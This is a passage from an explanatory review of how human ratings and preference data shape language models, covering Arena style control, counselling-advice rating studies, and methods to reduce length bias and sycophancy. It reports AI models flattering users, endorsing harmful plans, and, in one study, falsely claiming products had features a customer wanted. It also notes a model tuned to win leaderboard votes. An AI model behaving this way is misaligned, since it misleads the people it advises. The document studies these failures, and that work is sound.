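Users had several theories about the cause. Some blamed RLHF, saying raters reward replies that affirm their views, though such explanations made up only about 0.05% of the discussion. Others thought the company wanted to keep people engaged, or that the model reflected what users asked of it. One pointed to an earlier GPT-4o system prompt that told the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone. OpenAI's emergency change to the system prompt shows that such instructions can affect the behaviour, but not that they caused it in April. These theories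 are evidence of what users believe, and most users cannot test them.

### Removing style from public rankings

Voters on Chatbot Arena, unlike people who press a thumbs-up button, compare two replies. Its operators have tried to separate the votes a model wins by its style from those it wins by other qualities. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method, called style control, which adds features of the two replies to the Bradley-Terry formula:

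P(A beats B) = σ( s_A − s_B + Σ γₖzₖ )

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, zₖ is the difference between their replies on style feature k, and γₖ is the weight that voters appear to give that feature. To calculate zₖ, LMSYS divided the difference between the two replies' values for the feature by the sum of those values, then normalised the result. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between replies of 20 and 40 tokens than between replies of 500 and 520.

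Length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two replies were otherwise evenly matched, a length difference of one normalised unit would give the longer one about a 56% chance of winning. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, probably because longer replies tend to contain more lists.

These small advantages changed some rankings a good deal. The table shows overall positions in August 2024, when many models were tied.

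| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The models are now obsolete, but the changes show how much a ranking can depend on presentation. Grok-2 mini fell twelve places. The leader kept its place, so style did not explain the whole ranking. Claude 3 Opus gained more from the correction for formatting than from the one for length, even though length had the greater weight overall.

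A corrected ranking still measures substance imperfectly. LMSYS notes that a reply may be longer because it explains its reasoning, in which case the method removes credit the reply deserved. The method also does not correct for reassurance or agreement, except where they make a reply longer. LMSYS said it hoped to run experiments that varied length and formatting at random.

In April 2025, Arena added emoji and emotional tone to the controls. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified each model's tone on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. With all the controls applied, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

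This finding may still be consistent with the analysis by Findeis and colleagues, who found almost no reward for friendliness or enthusiasm in Arena votes from 2024. Their strength score depends partly on how often the two replies differ in a trait. If one reply was more enthusiastic in only a tenth of pairs and won 64% of those, the score would be 0.03, the figure they reported for enthusiasm. Voters or models may also have changed between the two samples. And the 64% is a raw win rate, so if newer models are both more capable and more cheerful, part of it reflects their capability.

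Voters did not always prefer comforting replies, either. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to people who asked a model to mock them. Preferring emotional expression is different from preferring reassurance, and the tone labels do not record whether a reply agreed with the user.

Meta built the experimental Maverick for this kind of contest. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference", according to a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. The operators added the public version to the site and tightened their rules. Arena's votes thus influenced model development as well as rankings, since at least one company had prepared a special model to win them.

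Style effects also depend on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site returned to its ordinary formula, without style control, for ranking search assistants in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently. It kept a style-controlled ranking for text. In mid-2026, the user andreferretti's bug report, *Text style control is out of sync*, prompted a manual update to the downloadable copy of that ranking. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. It found that these votes favoured the reply on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier messages, and it added a correction for each.

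Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked AI agents by what happens while people work with them, such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to try again. Until September, one of these measures, the score for following corrections, counted only how a model responded after a user had corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Such measures are also hard to apply to personal advice, which seldom produces a file to download and may depend for its success on a conversation with someone else days later.

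Newer measures also depend on user votes. In July 2026, Arena's *Product Changelog* announced automatic rankings made by reward models built on millions of its users' preferences. If such a model has learned to favour length or cheerfulness, it will apply that preference to every new assistant it ranks, without any person reading the replies.

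## Counselling and professional advice: where lay and expert judgements differ

Users can say which reply they liked, but they may not know whether it was good advice. Researchers have therefore also asked doctors, therapists and psychiatrists to judge AI replies. These experts are still giving opinions based on reading the replies, and neither their judgements nor those of users show whether people were better off for following the advice.

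### Doctors' replies and chatbots' replies

In the best-known study, Ayers and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's and verified physicians' replies to 195 questions from a Reddit medical forum. Licensed health professionals preferred ChatGPT's reply in about 79% of evaluations and found it more empathetic, but the result does not show which replies patients would prefer.

ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words, while the physicians' averaged 52. A reply four times as long has room for sympathy, an explanation and advice on when to see a doctor, which a physician answering strangers in spare moments may leave out. Length could therefore explain much of the gap in ratings, even if raters do not like length for its own sake. The comparison also does not show how the same doctors would write to their own patients.

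*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison with a large sample of online participants, who also rated the chatbot's replies higher for empathy and quality, and liked and trusted them more. The chatbot's replies contained more validation and praise for seeking help, but also more medical information, so they differed from the physicians' in substance as well as tone. Participants also saw more empathy in replies they believed a physician had written, regardless of who wrote them. Chatbot replies presented as a physician's got the highest empathy ratings.

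Newer models still rate better than physicians on forum questions. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies to Reddit health questions favourably more than 90% of the time in nine of ten areas, while they rated replies from users tagged as physicians unfavourably at least 45% of the time in nine of the ten. The advantage is sometimes one of substance. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* found chatbots' answers more accurate and complete than an expert group's, and less often misleading or potentially harmful, though the researchers deliberately chose general questions that a chatbot could be expected to answer.

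The result reversed when the questions were harder and the human answers more careful. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used 70 queries that a German hospital's drug information centre had received, nearly all about individual patients. ChatGPT-3.5's answers were typically 186 words long and the centre's 77, but three doctors who did not know the source all preferred the centre's answers. The least experienced doctor gave the centre's answers a median of 5 out of 5 for quality of information and ChatGPT's a median of 2. All three found factual errors more often in ChatGPT's answers.

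ChatGPT-3.5 is obsolete, so this result is weak evidence about current models. It is stronger evidence about raters, because doctors who knew the subject did not reward the longer answer. The human standard had also changed, because a senior physician had approved each of the centre's answers, whereas nobody checks a forum reply before it appears.

### High ratings and few recommendations

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, asked 150 lay American adults and 23 licensed therapists to rate answers to questions from CounselChat, a public forum where licensed therapists answer anonymous users. They took 90 questions and paired a therapist's answer to each with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. They did not tell the raters beforehand that AI had written any of the answers.

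Lay raters and therapists both gave the AI answers higher scores for clarity, support, respect, answering the question and overall liking. The therapists also found them more professionally acceptable. But with only 23 therapists, most of the differences in their scores would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

The AI answers were much longer than the therapists'. Based on the reported effect sizes, a randomly chosen ChatGPT answer would be longer than a randomly chosen therapist's answer about 98% of the time, and a Gemini answer 83%. The AI answers also had a more positive tone and more hedging. The therapists' answers scored better on a standard readability formula, although raters found the AI answers clearer. Wang and colleagues did not adjust the ratings for length.

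Yet 76% of the lay participants said they would rather take a mental health question to a human therapist, and 9% leaned towards an AI. About a quarter of the therapists would recommend an AI to patients for general information. For the kind of advice given in therapy sessions, 70% were "extremely unlikely" to recommend one, and one therapist (4%) was "somewhat likely" to.

The therapists could approve of the answers and still have reservations about recommending their source, because a recommendation covers every answer a patient might later receive, not just the one being rated. They often mentioned the risk of incorrect or harmful content. Wang and colleagues had checked the answers by hand to make sure none was harmful, so the therapists never saw the failures that worried them. A dataset built from such ratings would record the therapists' approval without their reservations.

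A larger study, *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), asked 100 mental health professionals to rate answers to 100 CounselChat questions and look directly for faults. Five of them judged each answer without knowing who or what had written it. They also flagged advice that only a licensed professional should give, and only after assessing the person.

| Source of answer | Overall (1–5) | Empathy (1–5) | Toxicity (1–5, lower is better) | Flagged for medical advice |
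|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 4.22 | 1.36 | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 3.37 | 1.78 | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 2.76 | 1.64 | 8% |
| Online therapists | 2.60 | 2.72 | 2.56 | 17% |

The professionals liked Llama's answers best but flagged them twice as often as GPT-4's. About a third of GPT-4's answers declined to help and sent the person to a professional, which is an easy way to avoid giving improper advice. But the therapists' answers had the lowest ratings and the most flags, so high ratings did not always go with more flags. The flags also varied in seriousness. Some were for GPT-4 naming a type of antidepressant, and others were for suggestions of mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy.

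For each question, the test used the therapist's answer with the most public upvotes. Professionals often criticised these answers for unsupported assumptions or a dismissive tone, so popularity with the public did not guarantee professional approval. However, Li and colleagues did not have the less popular answers rated, so the most upvoted answers may still have been better than the rest.

Ten of the professionals then wrote 120 questions, 20 designed to provoke each of six faults. GPT-5 suggested specific therapy techniques in 85% of its answers to the relevant questions and medication in 47%, more than any of the other eight models. It was also among the least judgemental and made unsupported assumptions in 15% of answers, the lowest rate of the nine. A single rating of overall quality would hide the fact that GPT-5 did worst on two of the faults and best on another.

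### What lay readers overlook

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compared lay readers with trained ones and found that siding with the user is harder to spot than medical advice, which is fairly easy to recognise. GPT-5.6 Luna replied to 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two LLM judges scored the replies for soothing the user, reframing the situation, and endorsing the user's view of what had happened or who was to blame.

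The model's replies were more soothing when it played either a friend or a therapist. Compared with the model with no role, the friend endorsed the user's view more and reframed it less, while the therapist endorsed it less and reframed it more. The share of replies that agreed with the user's explanation of events was 13 percentage points higher for the friend than for the therapist, and the share that agreed with the user's moral judgement was 7 points higher. If told about the partner's messages, both might say how painful suspicion is, but the friend would be more likely to add that the partner's secrecy was the real problem.

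The researchers then showed 90 of the replies to 94 lay adults, and two annotators from a university counselling programme coded 60 of them. Both annotators marked 30 instances of endorsement, and a majority of the lay readers identified 18 of these. On a scale from 0 to 4, lay readers found the three versions about equally helpful, with averages of 2.73 for no role, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist.

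Training on such ratings would do little to push a model towards either the friend's manner or the therapist's. Participants in the *Science* experiments by Cheng and colleagues clearly preferred endorsement, but they were considering a real or imagined conflict of their own, and the replies took opposite sides. Chi and colleagues' readers judged strangers' posts, and the replies differed only in degree.

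The 60% detection rate is also imprecise because it comes from only 30 instances. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%, a range that includes the 67% that lay readers achieved for reframing. The trained annotators also often disagreed with each other about endorsement. Their agreement was 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the average lay score and the average annotator score was similar, at 0.41, although averaging tends to raise such figures.

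Chi and colleagues also accept that endorsement can be right, for instance when someone has been treated unfairly. Their annotators recorded whether a reply agreed with the user, but did not judge whether it should have. The experiment is therefore evidence that lay readers often fail to notice agreement, but not that they fail to notice bad advice.

### When the experts disagree

Replacing lay raters with professionals would help only if the professionals broadly agreed. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists each score the same 360 AI replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, after a 90-minute training session. The replies answered invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction.

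The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between replies. It ranged from 0.09 for how well a reply respected the limits of an AI's role to 0.30 for active listening. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.40 are poor. Disagreement was greatest for replies about hallucinations, suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and smallest for those about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

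Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists were applying different principles. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, because almost none explicitly reminded the user that the reply came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the second gave a 4. Averaging their scores gives those 163 replies a 3, which neither psychiatrist thought was the right score.

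The remaining psychiatrist cared most about whether the person would then seek help, and worried about a safe reply "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". On this view, warmth helps make advice effective, and a rater who rewards it may be making a sound clinical judgement.

In CounselBench, by contrast, professionals agreed closely. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.82 for overall quality, compared with 0.15 for overall agreement among the three psychiatrists. Differences in study design probably explain much of this gap. Li and colleagues had the same five people rate four very different answers to each question. Jafari and colleagues asked for scores on replies that were mostly fairly good, so there was less real variation to agree about. A rater who gives nearly every reply a 2 also can't show much agreement with the others.

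Professionals may therefore agree on which of two answers is better while disagreeing on how good either is. Preference training needs only the first judgement, which is a reason to collect comparisons rather than scores. But comparisons will not settle disputes of principle, such as whether a reply should contain an AI disclaimer. If one reply has a disclaimer and the other is slightly warmer, the choice between them will depend on which psychiatrist the developer hired.

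### Building preference data for counselling

One response is to write down professional principles and apply them consistently, as Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) did in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* for PsyCoPref, a dataset of about 36,000 pairs of replies. They worked with experts in social work and psychiatry to choose seven principles: empathy, relevance to the person, clarity and conciseness, avoiding harmful language, encouraging self-exploration, supporting autonomy and confidence, and recognising how ready the person is to change.

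The researchers collected 26,483 messages of the kind a client might send and had four models, drawn from a pool of 20, answer each one. GPT-4o then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on each of the experts' seven principles. In each pair, the reply with the higher average score counted as better, and the researchers kept only pairs whose averages differed by at least one point. Every preference in the dataset therefore comes from GPT-4o applying the experts' principles.

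Two psychotherapists checked a sample of 200 pairs. One agreed with GPT-4o's preference on 184, the other on 170, and they agreed with each other on 174. If they had to choose a winner each time, both agreed with GPT-4o on 164 pairs and both disagreed with it on 10. Each therapist agreed with GPT-4o about as often as with the other therapist, at least on pairs that were easy to tell apart.

Zhang and colleagues trained two Bradley-Terry reward models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on the pairs. Both predicted the preferred reply in about 98% of test pairs, compared with 58% to 87% for three leading general-purpose reward models. But GPT-4o had also labelled the test pairs, each of which consisted of the best and worst of four replies. The result shows that the reward models learned GPT-4o's scoring very well, but it doesn't measure how often they agree with therapists.

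The researchers then used the data to train assistants, which GPT-4o compared with its own replies:

| Llama 3 8B | Win rate, any length | Win rate, length matched to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| After DPO | 72.9% | 49.3% |
| After DPO repeated on its own new replies | 87.0% | 77.0% |

Ordinary DPO lost its whole advantage over GPT-4o when answers were matched for length, even though conciseness was one of the seven principles. The repeated version kept most of its lead. Both still did far better than the original model at matched length, so the gains from training did not come only from longer answers.

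PsyCoPref's principles matter as much as who applies them. They centre on the client, as much professional counselling does, and none covers fairness to other people. A reply might lose points for causing distress or undermining confidence if it tells a user plainly that reading the partner's messages was a breach of trust, but could do well if it invites the user to reflect on how the partner might feel. The principles therefore allow for accountable advice, particularly if the adviser leads the user towards it with questions, but do not directly reward it.

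Another approach starts from what patients want. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental disorder in the previous two years, and turned each person's answers into a written profile. Empathy was the top priority for 62.7%. That figure overstates the differences between the five qualities in the survey, whose average importance ratings ranged only from 4.16 to 4.35 out of 5. Safety was not among the five, but the researchers added it because clinical practice demands it.

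For each of 2,379 questions, GPT-5 then role-played 50 of the patient personas in turn and ranked five answers by a small model, Mistral-7B. The researchers combined the rankings and paired the highest-ranked answer with the lowest. The people behind the personas did not rank these answers, so the labels are GPT-5's predictions of what such patients would prefer.

To balance empathy against safety, the researchers adapted DPO. With one weight w for empathy and 1 − w for safety, the penalty for each pair is

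−log σ( (β/w) · Δ − ((1 − w)/w) · m )

Δ is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the more empathetic reply than the other reply's, β sets how strongly training penalises drift from the starting model, and m is how many points higher the empathetic reply scores for safety on a separate reward model. If w is one half, the first training step pushes towards the empathetic reply about 2.7 times as hard when it scores one point higher for safety as when it scores one point lower.

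In comparisons with six other models, the version trained on empathy alone won 93.6% of the time on empathy and 47.8% on safety. The balanced version won 77.6% of the time on empathy and 62.6% on safety. These scores are relative and average 50% across the seven models, so 47.8% does not mean that half the replies were unsafe. Judging by these figures, GPT-4o and the original Mistral averaged about 37% on safety. The empathy-only version looked no less safe than those two, but it missed much of the safety improvement that the balanced version achieved.

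GPT-5, playing patients, also judged safety in these comparisons. Clinicians did check a later version trained on six criteria, and they preferred it to the original on every criterion without knowing which model was which. They agreed with one another only slightly more than chance on overall preference, and somewhat more on safety. Beikzadeh and colleagues report that the GPT-5 evaluator matched the clinicians' majority on 70.3% of questions without a tie, compared with 65.5% for an individual clinician. But the evaluator chose the trained model every time, so the 70.3% is just the share of those questions on which most clinicians preferred that model, and isn't evidence that GPT-5 can tell which individual replies clinicians will like.

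Other tests of AI judges in counselling have had mixed results. Li and colleagues found that nine AI judges generally overrated AI answers and gave the best possible toxicity score even to answers that professionals had flagged. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026) compared four judges with human experts and found them reliable on guidance and information, less precise on empathy, and sometimes unreliable on safety. Chi and colleagues' two newer judges did better, with scores of 0.63 and 0.65 for agreement with the trained annotators on endorsement. However, their task was to detect narrowly defined behaviour, which is easier than deciding whether advice is good.

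### Public votes on advice

A third source of labels is the public. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *AdvisorQA*, collected 10,350 requests for advice from Reddit, on matters such as how to discover a girlfriend's ring size in secret. Each had about nine answers and 164 upvotes in total. To learn from whole rankings, the researchers used the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula:

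P(ranking) = ∏ₖ e^(h(aₖ)) / Σᵢ≥ₖ e^(h(aᵢ))

Here h(aₖ) is the score of the answer in position k. The formula treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which voters pick the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. With two answers, it is the same as the Bradley-Terry model.

A reward model trained this way on five answers at a time picked the more popular of the top two answers 57.5% of the time, compared with 54.0% for GPT-4 and 66.7% for human judges. The researchers then took 300 pairs on which GPT-4 and the reward model disagreed and asked people why the winning answer was better. People tended to cite empathy, practicality and creativity when the reward model had been right, and more often cited ethics, clarity and constructiveness when GPT-4 had been right.

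Kim and colleagues also trained Llama and Mistral models on the data. Supervised fine-tuning made the models' advice more helpful by the voters' standard but less harmless according to a toxicity classifier. Reinforcement learning against the vote-trained reward model made it more helpful and less harmless still, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) recovered most of the lost harmlessness. Human evaluators saw equal improvement from reinforcement learning and DPO, so they did not penalise the less harmless advice that reinforcement learning produced. GPT-4 strongly preferred the DPO versions.

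This is not a fair estimate of how ordinary voters would affect a model, because the researchers deliberately took about a seventh of the training data, 1,350 discussions, from a sister forum that permits only unethical tips. Voters there reward tips that are clever and effective within the forum's rules, and the reward model had no way to distinguish the two forums' standards. The experiment does show that "helpful" can mean whatever a community has agreed to vote for. Kim and colleagues also found signs that answers gain votes simply by being posted early. The data do not record whether anyone tried the advice.

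### What happens after the advice

Trials of therapy chatbots track participants over time. Woebot, which delivers cognitive behavioural therapy through structured conversations, reduced self-reported symptoms of depression in a two-week randomised trial that Fitzpatrick and colleagues published in 2017. Heinz and colleagues later tested a purpose-built therapy chatbot based on an LLM, in what Beikzadeh and colleagues describe as the first clinical validation of such a system. Participants improved substantially and rated their bond with the chatbot as comparable to one with a human therapist.

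The later trial compared chatbot users with people on a waiting list. It is therefore good evidence that a carefully designed chatbot can help people more than waiting does, but it cannot show whether a franker or a more comforting chatbot would have helped them more. Results for purpose-built systems also may not apply to a general assistant that a company has trained partly on user ratings.

The most direct evidence on preference data comes from experiments that varied how much the assistant sided with the user. Ibrahim and colleagues tracked people's satisfaction with their social interactions, and Conlon and Schwardmann observed people's decisions. In both cases, ratings were a poor guide to the effects.

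We cannot tell from the studies of counselling replies whether professional approval predicts outcomes better than lay approval does. Chi and colleagues did not measure how users felt or behaved afterwards, and Beikzadeh and colleagues did not measure symptoms or whether people stayed in treatment. Wang and colleagues note that a poorly rated answer may still have more therapeutic value. This applies to the therapists' ratings in their study as well as the public's.

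Clinical outcomes would also leave out part of what makes advice accountable. An anxiety questionnaire might show that the user who read their partner's messages felt better after being told that doing so was understandable. It would not show whether the partner found out or received an apology. To learn that, researchers would also have to follow up with the partner, who never spoke to the assistant and may not know that the user did.

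## Attempts to make the signal reward better advice

Developers can change the training signal by correcting the reward model after people have rated the replies, asking raters a different question, delaying ratings until raters know how things turned out, or training on something other than ratings. Most tests of these methods have used factual questions, shopping or general requests, so the results are only a partial guide to how well the methods would work for personal advice.

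### Taking length out of the score

A reward model fitted to raters' choices learns to reward length along with everything else raters liked. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tried to separate length from the rest by training a large model and a small one together. They added random noise to the small model's input so that it could still pick up a reply's length but hardly any of its meaning. Training adjusted both models until their combined score predicted the raters' choices. Because the small model already accounted for length, training did less to make the large one reward it. The researchers then discarded the small model and trained the assistant using only the large one.

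In one test, ordinary RLHF made replies 34% longer than the fine-tuned model's, while the corrected version made them 14% longer. Human annotators preferred the corrected version about 57% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, but they judged only a limited number of replies. Shen and colleagues say their method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it.

Later methods measure the bias more closely. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, first train an ordinary reward model, then fit a small network that predicts its scores from length alone. They continue training the reward model with this penalty, averaged over the data:

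−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ) + | correlation(r, r̂) |

Here r is the reward model's score and r̂ is the score predicted from length. The first part keeps the model's scores consistent with the raters' choices, and the second pushes them away from what length alone could predict. The table shows how often three versions of a 7-billion-parameter reward model picked the reply that people had chosen.

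| Reward model | All pairs | Chosen reply was longer | Chosen reply was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Flat penalty per token | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| Fitted correction | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

The correction barely reduced overall accuracy. An assistant trained with it wrote replies averaging 174 tokens, compared with 254 under the ordinary reward model, and did slightly better in comparisons that adjusted for length. A flat penalty works poorly because, in the fitted curve, scores rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly.

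A flat penalty on length can make advice less safe. Suppose a reward model gives 1.0 points to a 60-token reply that tells the user to admit reading their partner's messages and apologise. A 100-token version adds a warning not to do this alone if the partner has been violent, and scores 1.3. A penalty of 0.01 points per token leaves the short reply with 0.4 points and the safer one with 0.3, so training would favour leaving the warning out. The penalty would deduct the same 0.4 points for 40 tokens of repeated comfort as for the 40-token warning.

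Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from the principle that a reply's score should stay the same if only its length changes. They can't observe the same reply at two lengths, so they enforce a weaker condition by grouping replies by length and penalising the reward model when its scores are distributed differently across groups. On general instructions, this worked better than subtracting a length penalty.

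With either of the 2025 methods, a reward model can still learn that a particular warning is valuable. But both methods push the scores of long and short replies towards the same average, which is wrong wherever good advice tends to need more words. Zhao and colleagues themselves doubt that people's real preferences are independent of length, because a thorough explanation is often better than a brief, vague one.

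### Subtracting a measure of agreement

Developers can treat agreement the same way if they can detect it. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe to detect sycophancy from a reward model's internal activations, using about 400 examples labelled as sycophantic or not. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's output from the reward.

The researchers tested the corrected reward on comments about 300 poems. The assistant commented on each poem three times: with no hint of the user's opinion, after the user said they really liked the poem, and after they said they really disliked it. The user's opinion affected the comments more when the researchers picked the best of up to 32 drafts with the original reward model, and less when they used the corrected reward.

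Picking drafts with a second reward model reduced sycophancy even before the correction, and the correction reduced it further. That model had learned only from synthetic preferences, so it may not have picked up the raters' bias, but Papadatos and Freedman also suggest that it may have been too small to learn to favour sycophancy.

The probe may have learned to penalise any strong opinion, not just unwarranted agreement, because in the poem examples used to train it, the sycophantic comment was positive or negative to match the user and the other was neutral. Penalising strong opinions does little harm when nobody has judged whether the poems are good, but a neutral reply to someone who has read a partner's messages can pass for approval. The researchers did not use the corrected reward in reinforcement learning, and they left its effect on general performance for later work.

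Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising. They say that reducing sycophancy is fairly easy with a reliable detector, and that the harder question is whether developers can do it without losing the other benefits of preference training. They did not test whether their penalty preserves more of those benefits than a cruder one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people's strongest preferences for agreeable replies often occurred where agreement was appropriate, so a penalty on all agreement would probably lose some of the benefits.

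Wang and colleagues also tested their method on replies that agree with the user. They built a dataset in which the preferred reply usually began "Yes, you are right", then trained one model with an ordinary reward and others with corrected rewards. For 93% of test prompts, all 50 replies sampled from the ordinary-reward model contained the phrase. The best correction reduced that share to 20%.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks because the measure requires the phrase in all 50 replies, which makes it very sensitive to occasional omissions. If each reply independently had a 97% chance of containing the phrase, all 50 would contain it only about 22% of the time, so the model could still have used it in nearly every reply. The user's suggested answer was correct in these prompts, so the experiment tested whether training could remove a verbal habit, not whether the model would contradict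 a user who was wrong.

Removing bad examples from the preference data is another option, but it fails if the problem doesn't come from particular examples. Blank and colleagues tried it on the pairs that had taught OLMo 3 to abandon correct answers. They scored each pair by how closely the difference between its two replies matched the change that training had produced inside the model. Removing 60,000 of the pairs did not reduce the sycophancy, although the same technique had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63% after half as many pairs were removed.

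Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, had more success reducing the kind of sycophancy that Blank and colleagues studied. They left the preference data unchanged and added a penalty to DPO that grows with the square of how much the model's preference between two replies depends on an internal signal for sycophancy. The model can still detect that a reply agrees with the user, but training discourages it from favouring the reply for that reason. This reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and preserved their general abilities.

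Training against an internal signal can also change how the model represents it, so the original detector may stop working while the behaviour continues. In these experiments, the researchers restored detection by fitting a new probe after training. Their results are encouraging for factual questions, but unwarranted agreement in a quarrel is harder to recognise because someone must first decide what agreement was warranted.

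### Giving the other people a say

If a developer asks raters only which reply is better, each rater decides how much comfort should count. The developer could instead ask them to rate separately how warm, accurate and accountable each reply is. A rater might give the reassuring reply about the partner's messages 5 out of 5 for warmth and 1 for accountability, and the frank reply 4 for warmth and 5 for accountability. The developer could then choose not to reward warmth in any reply that scored badly on accountability.

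The evidence for such designs is indirect. When Hosking and colleagues gave crowdworkers a checklist of errors, the workers' quality scores reflected those errors better, but none of the errors were moral. PsyCoPref applied experts' written principles to counselling, and Beikzadeh and colleagues balanced empathy against safety, but in both projects the preferences came from GPT models. Experts' disagreements also carry over into their rubrics, as the three psychiatrists' incompatible views on AI disclaimers showed.

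Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, went further and trained models on interpersonal conflicts. They argue that models side with users partly because training ignores everyone else whom the advice affects. Their method, PlurPO, has four steps:

1. A frozen copy of the model reads the user's message and picks three other people with a stake in the situation.
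2. The model in training writes ten replies, some of them from those people's points of view.
3. The frozen copy judges whether each reply endorses or criticises the user, then simulates whether each person, including the user, would accept that stance or veto it.
4. Replies that everyone accepts become the preferred replies in training pairs, and replies that anyone vetoes become the rejected ones.

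For example, if the user had read a partner's messages, the simulated partner would probably veto a reply saying that anyone would have done the same. The researchers then trained the model on these pairs with a variant of DPO and repeated the process. The table gives the results on new prompts of the same kinds.

| Test | Before | After PlurPO |
|---|---|---|
| General advice: gap from people's rate of endorsement | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
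| Stated intention to cause harm: endorses it | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Reddit users judged at fault: clears them | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Same quarrel told from both sides: clears both | 62.9% | 26.6% |

These improvements are large, and the models still followed general instructions as well as before. However, the first two rows count only replies that took an explicit side. For Qwen3-8B, the main model tested, such replies made up 12% of replies to general requests before training and 28% after, so most still took no side. On harmful intentions, the share rose from 16% to 86%.

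Training a model to be neutral did not solve the problem. The researchers trained one to prefer replies that took no side, and its replies almost never explicitly endorsed or criticised a harmful plan. But they accepted the user's framing and offered comfort significantly more often than the PlurPO model's replies did. When a man said he had cheated on his girlfriend, the neutral model's reply described his feelings as valid, while the PlurPO model's reply called cheating a betrayal of trust.

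PlurPO has weaknesses of its own. The simulated partner knows only what the user has written, so if the user doesn't mention having promised never to look, the partner can't object that the promise was broken. Showing raters the partner's own account would fix this, but an assistant seldom has one. The veto could also protect someone who doesn't deserve it, since a violent partner might object to any reply that supports the user. Because the simulated people react only to whether a reply endorses or criticises the user, the method doesn't directly reward a good suggestion for repairing the harm.

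The simulations need many generated replies for each prompt, although pairs made for the 8-billion-parameter model also worked for a 32-billion-parameter one. Some models began to answer as if they were the injured person and described their own hurt feelings, and correcting this took another round of training. AI judges scored the replies, and the researchers did not test whether real users would accept the franker ones or act on them.

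### Rating advice after the outcome

A rater who has just read a reply has to guess how well the advice will work, and the reply itself influences that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose letting raters see an outcome first. A simulated user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, a language model simulates what happens next, and only then does the rater judge the conversation. The two kinds of feedback estimate different things:

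immediate rating ≈ average benefit over the outcomes the user expects after reading the reply

hindsight rating ≈ average benefit over the outcomes the simulator predicts for the user's decision

The reply can affect the hindsight rating by changing what the user does, but not by making the user too optimistic about the result. Suppose keeping quiet about the partner's messages is worth 0.3 to the user if the partner never finds out and −1 if the partner does. If a reassuring reply convinces the user that the risk of discovery is 5%, the user will expect keeping quiet to be worth about 0.24. If the simulator's estimate of the risk is 40%, the expected value is −0.22.

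Liang and colleagues tested the method with small Llama models that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the assistant could see each product's features but the user could not. Training on immediate feedback raised users' satisfaction but made their purchases worse. In one case, the assistant trained this way falsely said two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, while the version trained with hindsight said none did.

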